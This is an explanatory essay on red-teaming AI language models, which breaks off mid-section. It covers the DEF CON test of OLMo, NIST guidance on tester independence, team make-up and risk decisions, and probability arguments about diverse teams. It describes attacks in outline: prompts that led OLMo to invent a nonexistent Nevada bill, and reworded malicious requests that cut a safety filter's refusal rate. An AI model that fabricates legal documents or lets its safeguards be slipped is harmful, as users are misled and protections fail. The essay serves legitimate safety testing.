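# Red-teaming AI systems: who should be on the team, how independent it should be, and how its findings inform risk decisions

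## What a red team does and what it produces

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail, to find its flaws before people rely on it or soon after. The people who do this, sometimes with AI tools, are called the red team, while those who design, train and ship the system are the build team. Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have red-teamed their large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and governments have written the practice into AI policy.

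A red team produces findings, which are documented failures of a system under stated conditions. Whether the system's risk is still acceptable for a given use is a separate judgement, the verdict, which other people often make.

### One exercise, from brief to finding

In August 2024 the AI Village, a volunteer group at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, invited attendees to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened out harmful requests and replies. Any measure like this that prevents or limits harmful behaviour is called a safeguard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) records 495 participants, 200 reports and $7,400 in prize money.

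Participants worked from OLMo's model card, a document in which a developer sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. They had to show behaviour that contradicted the card or that the card ought to have covered. Some of the card's claims were rates, such as refusing at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer could not disprove such a claim, because the card allowed for up to one in twenty.

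Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report and described the work in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The card contained nothing about legal advice. Shea-Blymyer recalled a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for legal research, with bad results, and began by trying to get OLMo to agree with common misconceptions about the law. This worked, but someone had to read each answer closely to tell whether it was wrong, so Shea-Blymyer switched to asking about laws that do not exist. In one prompt, Shea-Blymyer posed as a lawyer with a food-truck case and asked for a summary of a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". OLMo produced one, with a bill number. Because no such bill exists, any summary counted as a failure.

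The first report included eight prompts of this kind, with success statistics for each. The judges replied that it had great potential but needed 20 different prompts, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more. The final report documented that OLMo does not refuse to give legal advice, that some of the advice is wrong, and that the model fabricates legal documents when a prompt refers to a fictitious one.

A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged this finding. The panel described its role, in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, as that of a company deciding what to do about reported flaws. It added a warning to the model card that OLMo may give professional advice by accident and does not replace a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues note that the Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in other documentation,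 which the participants had not seen.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy's. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

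Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems the way an intruder would. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. Red-teaming came late to generative AI but caught on quickly. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by the following August DEF CON was hosting what CyberScoop described as probably the largest public red-teaming exercise until then, in a discipline with few standards. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) notes that by July 2026 OpenAI had built GPT-Red, a language model that automatically looks for weaknesses in other language models.

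Testers look for different problems in language models than they do in security work. A vulnerability in ordinary software usually matters because an attacker can exploit it, but a language model can harm a user even when nobody is attacking. McGregor and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that chatbots had invented. The same prompt can also produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time, so testers have to ask whether a failure is systematic or one of the errors expected from a known error rate.

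Military red teams challenged a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it, while most AI red teams attack a product that already exists. Majumdar and colleagues think something was lost in this change, and they would start red-teaming at a project's inception, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. Their complaint fairly describes common practice, but testing an existing product can still expose an early assumption. The legal-advice report, for example, showed that a model card was so broad that a reader could take it to cover professional advice.

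### Who takes part, according to the official definitions

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as organised testing to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and "in collaboration with developers of AI". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still has the definition in its glossary, under *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. In July 2024 NIST, which publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk, also issued its own, similar definition for generative AI. It describes red-teaming as a structured exercise to probe a system for flaws such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs, often "in collaboration with system developers".

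Both definitions describe testers working with the developer, though the word "often" allows for testing without the developer. Another US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the practice in *AI Red Teaming* as third-party evaluation of safety and security. Under that definition, even a month of attacks on OLMo by the Allen Institute's own staff would not count as red-teaming.

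The 2023 definition is also wider than the one security professionals use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* observes that it covers more than security and does not strictly require adversarial methods. Feffer and colleagues object that the definition leaves out most of what an organiser needs to know, including who besides the developer should take part, what resources they should have, and how to report and manage the risks they find.

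Working with a developer can give testers better access but also put them under its control. Independence here means freedom from the build team's control over the testers' pay, scope, access and publication, and it comes in degrees. The DEF CON participants chose their own targets within the model card and wrote openly about the results, but a panel that included the developer decided which reports earned money. An outside evaluator, such as a government institute, a university or a non-profit, works for neither the developer nor its owner, but can still depend on the developer for access.

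### Benchmarks, audits and field tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, which makes models comparable but leaves anything outside the set untested. HarmBench, one of the benchmarks behind OLMo's model card, has a cybercrime category that covers only hacking, malware and defeating CAPTCHAs. Its copyright items mostly follow a single template, a request for the lyrics of a named song. AI Village's *Rubric*, the grading guide for the exercise, suggested supplying the opening verses instead, to see whether the model would continue them. A red team can vary its approach like this as it goes. NIST values red-teaming competitions because they show what dedicated attackers can find against models that already resist the known, static attacks.

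An audit checks a system against a standard. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. A team that built the system has reason to withhold its concerns if it faces a pass-or-fail judgement. The DEF CON exercise resembled an audit in that participants tested models against a written document, but the organisers had filled that document with claims too ambitious for any model to meet, in order to prompt reports.

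Field tests examine how people use a system under conditions like those of its deployment. According to NIST, field tests with large groups of users can produce estimates of how likely a harm is in practice. Red-team results cannot provide such estimates, because a red team deliberately searches for problems.

Some exercises are borderline cases of red teaming. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students and engineers to test ChatGPT on medical tasks, with no involvement from its developer. They asked participants for difficult but realistic prompts that might expose weaknesses. They later used the same 376 prompts as a benchmark for a model that OpenAI released after the event.

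A red team adds a search for failures to what these methods offer, but that search can be narrow. Coverage is the share of a system's possible failures that an exercise had a real chance of exposing. Nobody has a full list of a language model's possible failures, so a team can argue that its coverage is good but can rarely measure it. An exercise can produce many findings and still have poor coverage. In the public exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers short of time kept returning to whichever risk produced harmful outputs most easily, and may not have tested harder ones at all.

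### What a usable finding records

The judges' comments on Farley's early report at DEF CON, reproduced in Farley's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, show what separates a vague finding from a usable one. Farley had noticed strange behaviour and sent in examples. The judges wanted a quotation of the passage in the model card that the examples contradicted. They also wanted the relative increase in the failure rate, calculated as (Y − X)/X, where X is the rate given in the card and Y is the rate the tester observed. A later report used 20 prompts, each run 25 times, and the judges still asked for more data.

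One of Farley's findings ended up in the card. When a user changed the wording of malicious requests in a certain way, the refusal rate could drop from a nominal 90 percent to between 66 and 72 percent. The failure rate could therefore rise from 10 percent to between 28 and 34 percent, an increase of 180 to 240 percent by the judges' formula. A report saying only that the filter can be fooled would also have been true, but it would have given the build team nothing to check or fix.

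Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for organisers, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) has a shorter one. Taken together with the practice in these two exercises, they suggest that a finding should record:

- The version of the system, with its safeguards and settings. The organisers at DEF CON had set WildGuard to send harmful requests back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which was weaker than a guaranteed refusal. McGregor and colleagues noticed this only while processing reports, so some findings about "OLMo" partly reflected that setting.
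- The access the testers had, whether through a chat window, a programming interface or the model's internal parameters. Experts sometimes receive a version without safeguards, and a failure there may never reach a customer.
- The instructions they worked under. Chang and colleagues told participants to leave out artificial provocations, such as telling the model that it is a racist doctor. Other instructions would have produced other failures.
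- The exact steps, with every prompt and output. The DEF CON software logged them all, so nobody could present only the runs that failed.
- The number of attempts, and how many of them succeeded.
- How the testers judged success. In the medical exercise two medical students graded each response and a third settled disagreements.
- The suspected severity: who could come to harm, and how badly. It is only suspected because the red team sees outputs and seldom their consequences. The DEF CON panel found that harmfulness could depend on why a user wanted the information.

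Counting attempts lets the team calculate the attack success rate, the share of red-team attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour. The rate means little without its denominator. Chang and colleagues put each of their 376 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and judged 303 of the 1,504 responses inappropriate, or 20.1 percent. But 178 of the 376 prompts, or 47 percent, drew an inappropriate response from at least one version. Neither figure estimates how often a doctor would get a bad answer in ordinary work. The record should also include the model version, since 81 prompts that the oldest model answered appropriately drew an inappropriate response from a newer one.

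Companies also use success rates to decide which reports to accept. Cyber Security News reports that OpenAI's safety bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports of flaws, accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. This threshold is a sensible way to sort a large number of reports, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker whose method works one time in five can try again.

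There is still no common form for reporting flaws in AI systems. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed standardised reports and a centre to route them to everyone a flaw affects. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched a public system along those lines in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), though at first only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. The paper behind it, *FLARE-AI*, compares 12 existing reporting systems and concludes that recipients lack standardised information for deciding what to handle first.

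Even a complete form leaves open who should fill it in. Shea-Blymyer, who had a background in policy research as well as in testing neural networks, found a flaw in a use that the model card had overlooked, while most participants targeted the filter. This is one anecdote, and comparisons between teams are needed to show whether mixed teams find more. The panel that ruled on the reports included the developer, which raises the question of whether testers outside the build team's control get different results. The prize-winning finding changed a model card, but it is still unclear how often findings lead a company to repair a system, delay it or keep it off the market.

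## What NIST advises on stress-testing, team make-up and claimed performance

NIST's advice on who should test an AI system and what to do with the results is part of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 after workshops and several public drafts. The framework is voluntary and lists outcomes that organisations should reach if they design, develop, use or evaluate AI. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome, along with questions to answer in writing and a reading list. Organisations can follow as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

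### The four functions

The outcomes fall under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each can be illustrated with a hypothetical gas supplier that wants to buy a chat assistant to answer customers' messages.

- Govern covers the organisation itself. The supplier decides who answers for the assistant's risks, how much risk it will tolerate and who can stop the project.
- Map covers the setting. The supplier works out who will write to the assistant and what could go wrong, for example that a customer reports a leak and gets advice on paying a bill.
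- Measure covers testing, both before launch and regularly afterwards.
- Manage covers the response. The supplier ranks the risks, decides what to do about each and decides whether to launch.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes the framework's four functions, and governing applies throughout the other three. Most users would move from governing to mapping, which should give them enough information for a first decision on whether to go ahead. Majumdar and colleagues would have a red team ask whether the problem needs AI at all. NIST makes that question part of mapping, and an organisation can settle it before any red team exists.

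Each outcome has a number, such as GOVERN 4.1 or MEASURE 2.7. In July 2024 NIST added a supplement for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which people usually call by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. It adds actions for many of the same outcomes, and its appendix has NIST's fullest account of who should be on a red team.

### How far testers should stand from the builders

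NIST's plainest statement on independence is in the Playbook's entry for GOVERN 4.1, an outcome about critical thinking and putting safety first. NIST describes red-teaming as adversarial testing under stress conditions to find ways a system can fail. The team should consist of outside experts or of staff who are "independent from internal AI actors". NIST uses "AI actors" for everyone with an active part in a system's life, including those who deploy or operate it. Taken literally, the rule excludes both the build team and the gas supplier's own staff who would run the assistant.

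NIST is less strict elsewhere. Under MEASURE 1.3, in NIST's *Measure* pages, regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. In the Profile, NIST advises organisations to check that the people conducting an exercise are not directly involved in developing the same model. An engineer who works on a different model at the same company would pass that check and could well pass under MEASURE 1.3, but would probably fail under GOVERN 4.1. NIST encourages organisations to apply the Playbook to generative AI as well, so a cautious reader would follow GOVERN 4.1, although the Profile supports a looser rule.

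Under GOVERN 2.1, on roles and responsibilities, NIST suggests managing development and testing separately, because people who have worked together on a system may fall into groupthink or be reluctant to give it up after a large investment. NIST also describes having testers report to executives or through a risk management department, which makes their work harder to bypass or ignore.

Getting a system changed takes authority as well as independence. Under GOVERN 4.1, NIST also recommends "effective challenge", in which experts question important design decisions and have the authority and standing to change them. That entry's reading list includes the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the risks of models used by banks. Bank supervisors still work with a similar idea. In 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its bank examiners a framework for evaluating banks'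 use of AI, with a component on internal audit and independent challenge.

Authority and independence can conflict. A senior engineer may have the authority to change a design but may also have helped to make it. An outside tester can show the gas supplier that its assistant overlooks leaks but cannot postpone the launch. NIST lists red-teaming as one way to promote effective challenge, along with model audits and "lines of defense", which are separate teams responsible for development, risk management and auditing. It acknowledges that small organisations may find separate teams impractical. Even so, they can name one person who receives the red team's findings and has the power to act on them.

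Under MEASURE 1.3, NIST also suggests that an organisation assess whether the testers have the independence, standing and resources to do the work, and whether its testing process gives anyone an incentive to identify risks. This and the advice on conflicts of interest under GOVERN 2.1 cover part of what independence means. In these entries, NIST does not say who should control the testers' scope or whether testers may publish their findings.

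In February 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, urged NIST to support guidelines that would give third parties authority over the methods and scope of their evaluations. It also wanted NIST to set minimum resources for auditors. One action in the Profile, published five months later, calls for independent evaluations whose type and robustness are proportionate to the risks identified, but it names no minimum.

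### Who else should be on the team

In GOVERN 3.1, NIST calls for decisions about AI risk to be informed by a diverse team throughout a system's life, with diversity covering demographics, discipline, experience, expertise and background. The *AI RMF Core* argues that people on such teams share their ideas and assumptions about a technology more openly, which gives them more chances to notice problems. If an organisation's own staff are not diverse enough, NIST suggests consulting outsiders. It also warns that without commitment from senior leaders, unstated incentives inside the organisation can cancel the benefits.

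The Profile applies this to red teams. According to NIST, the quality of a red team's output is related to the background and expertise of its members, who should know the subject and the social and cultural side of the place where people will use the system. For the gas supplier, that could mean recruiting a gas engineer, and also a call handler who knows how frightened customers actually describe a leak. NIST describes four kinds of team:

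- Members of the public who would use the system or deal with its outputs. They bring their own experience, may get instructions and materials, and can be more effective in large groups.
- Experts in a field such as medicine or biotechnology, or in the kind of testing involved.
- Experts and members of the public together, for cases where suitable experts are hard to recruit. The experts might check or modify prompts that the others have written. NIST thinks this may also widen coverage.
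- People working with generative AI. This can cost less than using people alone, and NIST notes that people and AI may be suited to drawing out different kinds of harm.

Real exercises do not always fit neatly into one of NIST's kinds of team. Chang and colleagues' mixed group comes close to the combined kind, while attendees at a hacking conference like DEF CON are neither all experts nor quite the general public. NIST says the choice depends on the use, but it gives no worked example and does not specify how large a "large" group is or which harms suit which testers. It is more definite that organisations should follow the rules for research on human subjects, including informed consent, and should compensate participants.

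### From a vendor's claim to a recorded gap

A red team can also compare the performance a developer claims for a system with what testers observe. Under MEASURE 2.7, which concerns security and resilience, NIST recommends red-team exercises for finding mismatches between the two. Under GOVERN 4.1, NIST also asks how revealing such mismatches might help users understand a system's limitations and anticipate risks. For example, a customer who knows that the gas supplier's assistant can overlook a leak has a reason to phone instead.

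Under MEASURE 1.1, NIST suggests choosing tests that show whether a system is fit for purpose and "functioning as claimed". The organisation should define acceptable limits for the system's errors and explain how it chose its measures, including any it considered but did not use. It should also document which risks it will not measure and why. These records make it harder to run several tests and report only the most favourable result.

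NIST does not define "stress conditions", but its suggestions under MEASURE 2.7 indicate what the term covers. The conditions include adversarial ones, where a person tries to defeat a safeguard and the team can record how long that takes, and unexpected events, such as the sudden failure of a connected service. NIST suggests measuring how the system responds and whether it returns to normal afterwards. It also advises organisations to document the range of conditions they tested along with the results.

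NIST doesn't set out a procedure for comparing a claim with what testers observe, but its suggestions can be combined into one. Suppose the vendor promises in its brochure that the assistant "reliably passes gas emergencies to a human". Nobody can test that claim because it doesn't specify how often the transfer must happen or what counts as an emergency. The supplier asks what the vendor means, and they agree on a narrower claim before testing starts: when a customer writes in English to report a smell of gas or a suspected leak, version 4 of the assistant, at its default settings, transfers the conversation to an operator in its first reply at least 98 percent of the time. The claimed failure rate is therefore at most 2 percent.

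The red team starts with plain reports of a leak, the easiest case for the assistant. It then makes the messages harder in ways that real customers might. The call handler on the team suggests burying the leak in a complaint about a bill, and the gas engineer suggests describing symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning.

| Condition | Messages | Not transferred | Failure rate | Compared with the claim |
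|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report of a leak | 200 | 2 | 1% | Consistent with it |
| Misspelt or abbreviated report | 100 | 5 | 5% | In doubt |
| Leak mentioned partway through a billing complaint | 100 | 22 | 22% | 20 points worse |
| Headache and drowsiness near a boiler, no mention of gas | 100 | 31 | 31% | Outside its wording |

The third row shows the clearest mismatch. The failure rate rose by (22 − 2)/2, or 1,000 percent, by the formula that the DEF CON judges used. A hundred messages is a small sample, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the 22 percent failure rate is about 15 to 31 percent, well above the claimed rate. For the misspelt reports, the interval is roughly 2 to 11 percent, so the team should test more of them before calling the claim false.

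The first row is consistent with the vendor's claim but does not confirm it. Its interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.6 percent, so the true failure rate on plain reports could still be above 2 percent. The team can record that it found no mismatch there.

The last row needs different treatment because the agreed statement covered only messages that report gas or a leak. The vendor could fairly object to listing those 31 failures as breaches of that statement. They are still a serious finding because they reveal a danger the statement didn't cover, much as Shea-Blymyer's report revealed a use missing from OLMo's model card.

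Pooling the rows would be a mistake because the combined miss rate depends on how many messages of each kind the team happened to write. Across the three conditions that the claim covers, the assistant missed 29 of 400 messages, or about 7 percent. With more plain reports, that rate would fall even if the assistant had not improved. Under MEASURE 1.3, NIST similarly recommends looking beyond averages to "pockets of failures" that could be costly.

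The team also switches off the operators' queue for ten minutes. Transfers resume when the queue comes back, so the system recovers. During the outage, however, customers who report a leak get a reply that tells them to wait for an operator but gives no emergency number. Counting successful transfers under normal conditions would not have revealed this problem.

In the Profile, NIST recommends evaluating claims about a model's capabilities with "empirically validated methods" and warns against extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests. It gives the example of professional licensing exams, which a system can pass without being valid or reliable in the profession. The warning also applies to red teams, since NIST notes that tests based on jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards with clever prompts) may not assess reliability systematically. The gas supplier's team has shown that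 the assistant fails on certain kinds of message, but not how often customers send them.

### From a finding to a decision

NIST says in the Profile that red-team results should be analysed further before an organisation uses them in decisions, but it does not describe the analysis. Part of that analysis follows from NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. A red team cannot provide the probability, so the organisation has to find it elsewhere.

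Suppose the gas supplier checks its records and finds that 60 customers in the past year mentioned a leak partway through a complaint about something else. If the assistant missed the same share of these messages as it did of the team's, it would have missed about 13 (60 × 0.22). The estimate is rough, because the team's messages may be harder or easier than real ones, but the supplier learns much more from it than from the 22 percent alone.

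NIST's *Manage* function covers the decision itself, starting in MANAGE 1.1 with whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The organisation should weigh the risks against the benefits, and NIST notes that AI may be the wrong solution for the task. Findings inform this decision, but NIST leaves it to the organisation. In the Profile, NIST suggests sharing test results before deployment with those who have authority to approve a release, and setting minimum thresholds in advance for a "go" or "no-go" decision. It also calls for a plan to halt a system whose risk proves unacceptable.

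MANAGE 1.2 lets organisations decide which risks to treat first based on impact, likelihood, or "available resources or methods". The last option is realistic, since no organisation can fix everything at once, but it also lets one start with whatever is cheapest to fix. NIST partly guards against this in MANAGE 1.3, which prioritises physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance and harm to individuals, groups or society. For example, a missed gas leak would rank high because it threatens physical safety, even if it were rare.

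MANAGE 1.3 also lists four possible responses to a risk that the organisation considers a high priority:

- Mitigate it. The vendor could make the assistant check every part of a message for signs of a leak.
- Transfer it. The supplier could require the vendor by contract to pay for any damage. This moves the cost, but the customer is in as much danger as before.
- Avoid it. The supplier could keep the assistant away from customers' messages altogether and use it only to help staff draft replies about bills.
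- Accept it. The supplier could launch the assistant as it is and record why it considers the risk tolerable.

These can be combined. Say the vendor changes the assistant. The red team then writes 100 new billing complaints that mention a leak, because reusing the old ones might show only that the vendor had fixed those particular messages. The assistant misses three of the new ones. By the same rough estimate as before, it would miss about two real reports a year. The supplier then puts the emergency number above the chat window and decides to launch.

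NIST defines residual risk, the risk that remains after these measures, as the sum of all unmitigated risks. Under MANAGE 1.4, it asks organisations to document what remains for the system's buyers and end users. The record should show which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely mitigated. Buyers should also learn about known limitations, the requirements for safe operation and any suggested warning labels. The sentence about professional advice that the DEF CON panel added to OLMo's model card is a small example of such a disclosure. For the gas supplier, the record would include the three missed messages and the symptom reports, which nobody has fixed yet.

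### Where the advice stops short

NIST's advice is in a sensible order, and an organisation that followed all of it would learn a good deal about its system. But the advice is voluntary and organisations can choose which parts to follow, so following "the NIST framework" can mean very different things. The gas supplier could borrow two engineers from another of the vendor's products, give them an afternoon and still meet the Profile's condition that testers should not be developing the same model. Another supplier could pay an outside laboratory for a month's work. Both could truthfully say that they had used NIST's guidance on red-teaming, and a customer could not tell the difference without seeing the test records.

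NIST sets no minimum for diversity or independence. That is partly defensible, because the framework has to serve everything from hospital software to chatbots, and a minimum that suited one would not suit another. NIST also describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, so a number chosen now might rest on little evidence, and companies might treat it as a target. NIST could still require more disclosure without setting a number, for instance about who paid the testers and who chose the scope.

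NIST also gives little evidence for this advice. It explains why diverse or independent teams should find more problems, but it does not report how many more they find. Its reasons may be right, but they are still hypotheses when applied to red teams. The reading list for GOVERN 3.1 has nine items, including a field experiment on biased programmers and a study of top management teams and innovation, but none of the titles mentions red-teaming.

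NIST has begun to do more measuring itself. Its ARIA pilot combined red-teaming with model testing and field testing (NIST, 2025). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. That could help to check some claims, especially if developers have not seen the data beforehand. In August 2026 NIST also published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 6 October. Like the framework, the draft leaves organisations to set their own objectives, and it offers a four-stage method for building tests around them.

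### The revision and the diversity provisions

NIST says it is still revising the framework and will update the Playbook only after it finishes. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. For now, the diversity provisions keep their original wording.

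NIST's advice on diverse teams is unlikely to survive unchanged. It sits in GOVERN 3, which opens with the words "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". The references to demographic variety in GOVERN 3.1 and MEASURE 1.3 also look at risk of removal. The instruction to revise the framework does not mention subject expertise, outside testers or the separation of testing from development, so NIST could keep that advice as it is. Removing references to misinformation could also matter, because organisations that use the framework to decide what to test would no longer find the topic there.

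Readers looking for the current text may also notice a change in terminology. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's main page on the subject is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

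## What probability says about mixed teams and about findings

Probability can show what must be true of a red team's members for a mixed team to find more flaws. It can also show how much anyone can conclude from a failure, or from a long search that found none. It cannot show how many more flaws a diverse team finds, and NIST's advice does not give that number either.

### When a different tester adds more than a similar one

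Suppose nobody has yet found two of the flaws in the gas supplier's assistant. It overlooks leaks mentioned in billing complaints, and it does not recognise carbon monoxide symptoms. A call handler who tests the assistant for a day has a 0.5 chance of finding the billing flaw but only a 0.05 chance of finding the carbon monoxide flaw.

A team misses a flaw only if every member misses it. If tester i finds the flaw with probability p_i, independently of the others, the chance that they all miss it is the product of the terms (1 − p_i). The team's chance of finding it is therefore

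1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where Π stands for multiplying the terms for all the testers. Adding up this chance for each flaw gives the number of flaws the team can expect to find.

Two call handlers with the same skills have a 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 chance of finding the billing flaw and a 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975 chance of finding the carbon monoxide flaw, so on average they find 0.85 flaws. If a gas engineer with a 0.05 chance of finding the billing flaw and a 0.5 chance of finding the carbon monoxide flaw replaces one of them, the pair has a 1 − (0.5 × 0.95) = 0.525 chance of finding each flaw and finds 1.05 on average. If the replacement is instead a web designer with chances of 0.05 and 0.1, the pair is still mixed but finds only 0.67 flaws on average.

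| Team | Billing flaw | Carbon monoxide flaw | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call handler | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Two call handlers | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Call handler and gas engineer | 0.525 | 0.525 | 1.05 |
| Call handler and web designer | 0.525 | 0.145 | 0.67 |

A tester's different background helps only where it brings skill that the team lacks. For each flaw, a new tester raises the expected number of flaws found by their chance of finding it multiplied by the chance that the rest of the team would miss it. The gas engineer adds (0.05 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5 to that number, a second call handler adds about 0.3, and the web designer adds 0.12. A tester as weak as the web designer on the billing flaw would need a chance of about 0.29 of finding the carbon monoxide flaw to add as much as a second call handler.

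This calculation counts both flaws equally. If the carbon monoxide flaw were ten times as harmful as the other, the web designer would add 0.975 to a count weighted by harm, and the second call handler would add only 0.725. Choosing the team that produces the most findings can therefore mean preventing less harm than another team would.

No organiser knows these probabilities in advance, because that would require already knowing the flaws. The formula is still useful for recruitment because it helps organisers consider what the current team would probably miss and whether a candidate has a real chance of finding it.

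### The theorem that "diversity trumps ability"

Hong and Page (2004) make the best-known mathematical argument for mixed teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They argue that a random group of capable people can beat a group of the individually best ones. Their argument concerns functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. They distinguish this from identity diversity, such as differences in demographics or training, and warn that identity-diverse groups often have more conflict and less trust. NIST's advice on diverse teams covers both kinds of diversity, so the theorem could support only part of that advice.

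Hong and Page began with a simulation that placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a search procedure with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tried each step in turn, moved whenever the new point had a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to a higher one. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and they took turns until none could find a higher value.

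With step lengths of up to 12, the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56 over 50 trials, while ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck at the same points. In one typical run, the random solvers averaged 85.6 individually, against 87.1 for the best solvers, but did better as a group.

The theorem is meant to explain this result. It applies when no solver makes a solution worse, no solver can always find the best solution alone, and, for any solution except the best, at least one solver can improve on it. There must also be a single best solver. Hong and Page claim that under these conditions, a random group beats a group of the best solvers at some group sizes.

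Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that the theorem is false as stated. If two solutions have equal value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the whole group can get stuck short of the best solution. Requiring every solution to have a different value repairs the theorem, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial.

The reason is easiest to see in Thompson's example of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. Keeping only the fifty best picks from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly give fifty copies of the top solver. The theorem treats fifty copies as no better than one, and by assumption one solver sometimes fails. It therefore compares the whole pool with one of its members, which is of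 little help to an employer, who cannot hire the same person fifty times. Hong and Page acknowledge that the identical copies are an artefact of their simplified version, and say that in a more general one the best solvers are similar but not identical.

Red teams can also benefit from adding a tester similar to one they already have. In the coverage formula, a second call handler raised the expected number of flaws found from 0.55 to 0.85, because a similar person may find flaws that the first one missed by chance. Running the same language model again can also produce a different attack. The theorem leaves out this benefit and so overstates the disadvantage of recruiting similar testers.

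Thompson also reproduced the simulation but attributed its result to randomness. Groups chosen to maximize Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than the median random group. The abstract of *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a 2017 reply, calls Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, although the paper treats the point about randomness as valuable.

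*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) gives a better explanation. The original measure compares step lengths position by position, so it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though both solvers take the same steps. Groups chosen to cover as much of the available range of steps as possible beat the random ones. They did better because they had more different steps to try, which is close to what increases coverage in the formula.

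Grim and colleagues also found limits to the original result. On a circle of random values, a solver that does well on one problem has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are only the luckiest. The researchers then smoothed the values so that neighbouring points were similar. Some step lengths then worked well across problems, which is closer to expertise, and groups of the best performers did slightly better than random groups (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). A wider choice of steps or a larger group shifted the advantage back towards random groups. Groups that combined top performers with randomly chosen solvers often did better than either type of group.

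The dispute has continued. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, rejects the replies to Thompson and derives the theorem's main conclusion almost directly from its assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

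The critics are right about the theorem. It assumes that someone in the pool can always make progress, which is what the organiser of a red team needs to find out. The simulation supports a more modest point, that strong performers with similar methods can get stuck at the same point in a problem. Whether past performance should decide who joins a red team depends on how well skill carries over to the new task. A specialist whose jailbreaks have worked on several models will probably succeed on the next one, but that record is little evidence that the specialist knows how customers describe a gas leak.

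### Testers who work apart can still miss the same flaws

The coverage formula also assumes that testers search independently, which keeping them in separate rooms does not guarantee. Software engineers had the same problem with N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write the same program and the system takes the majority answer. If the programmers' mistakes are independent, two versions will rarely fail on the same input.

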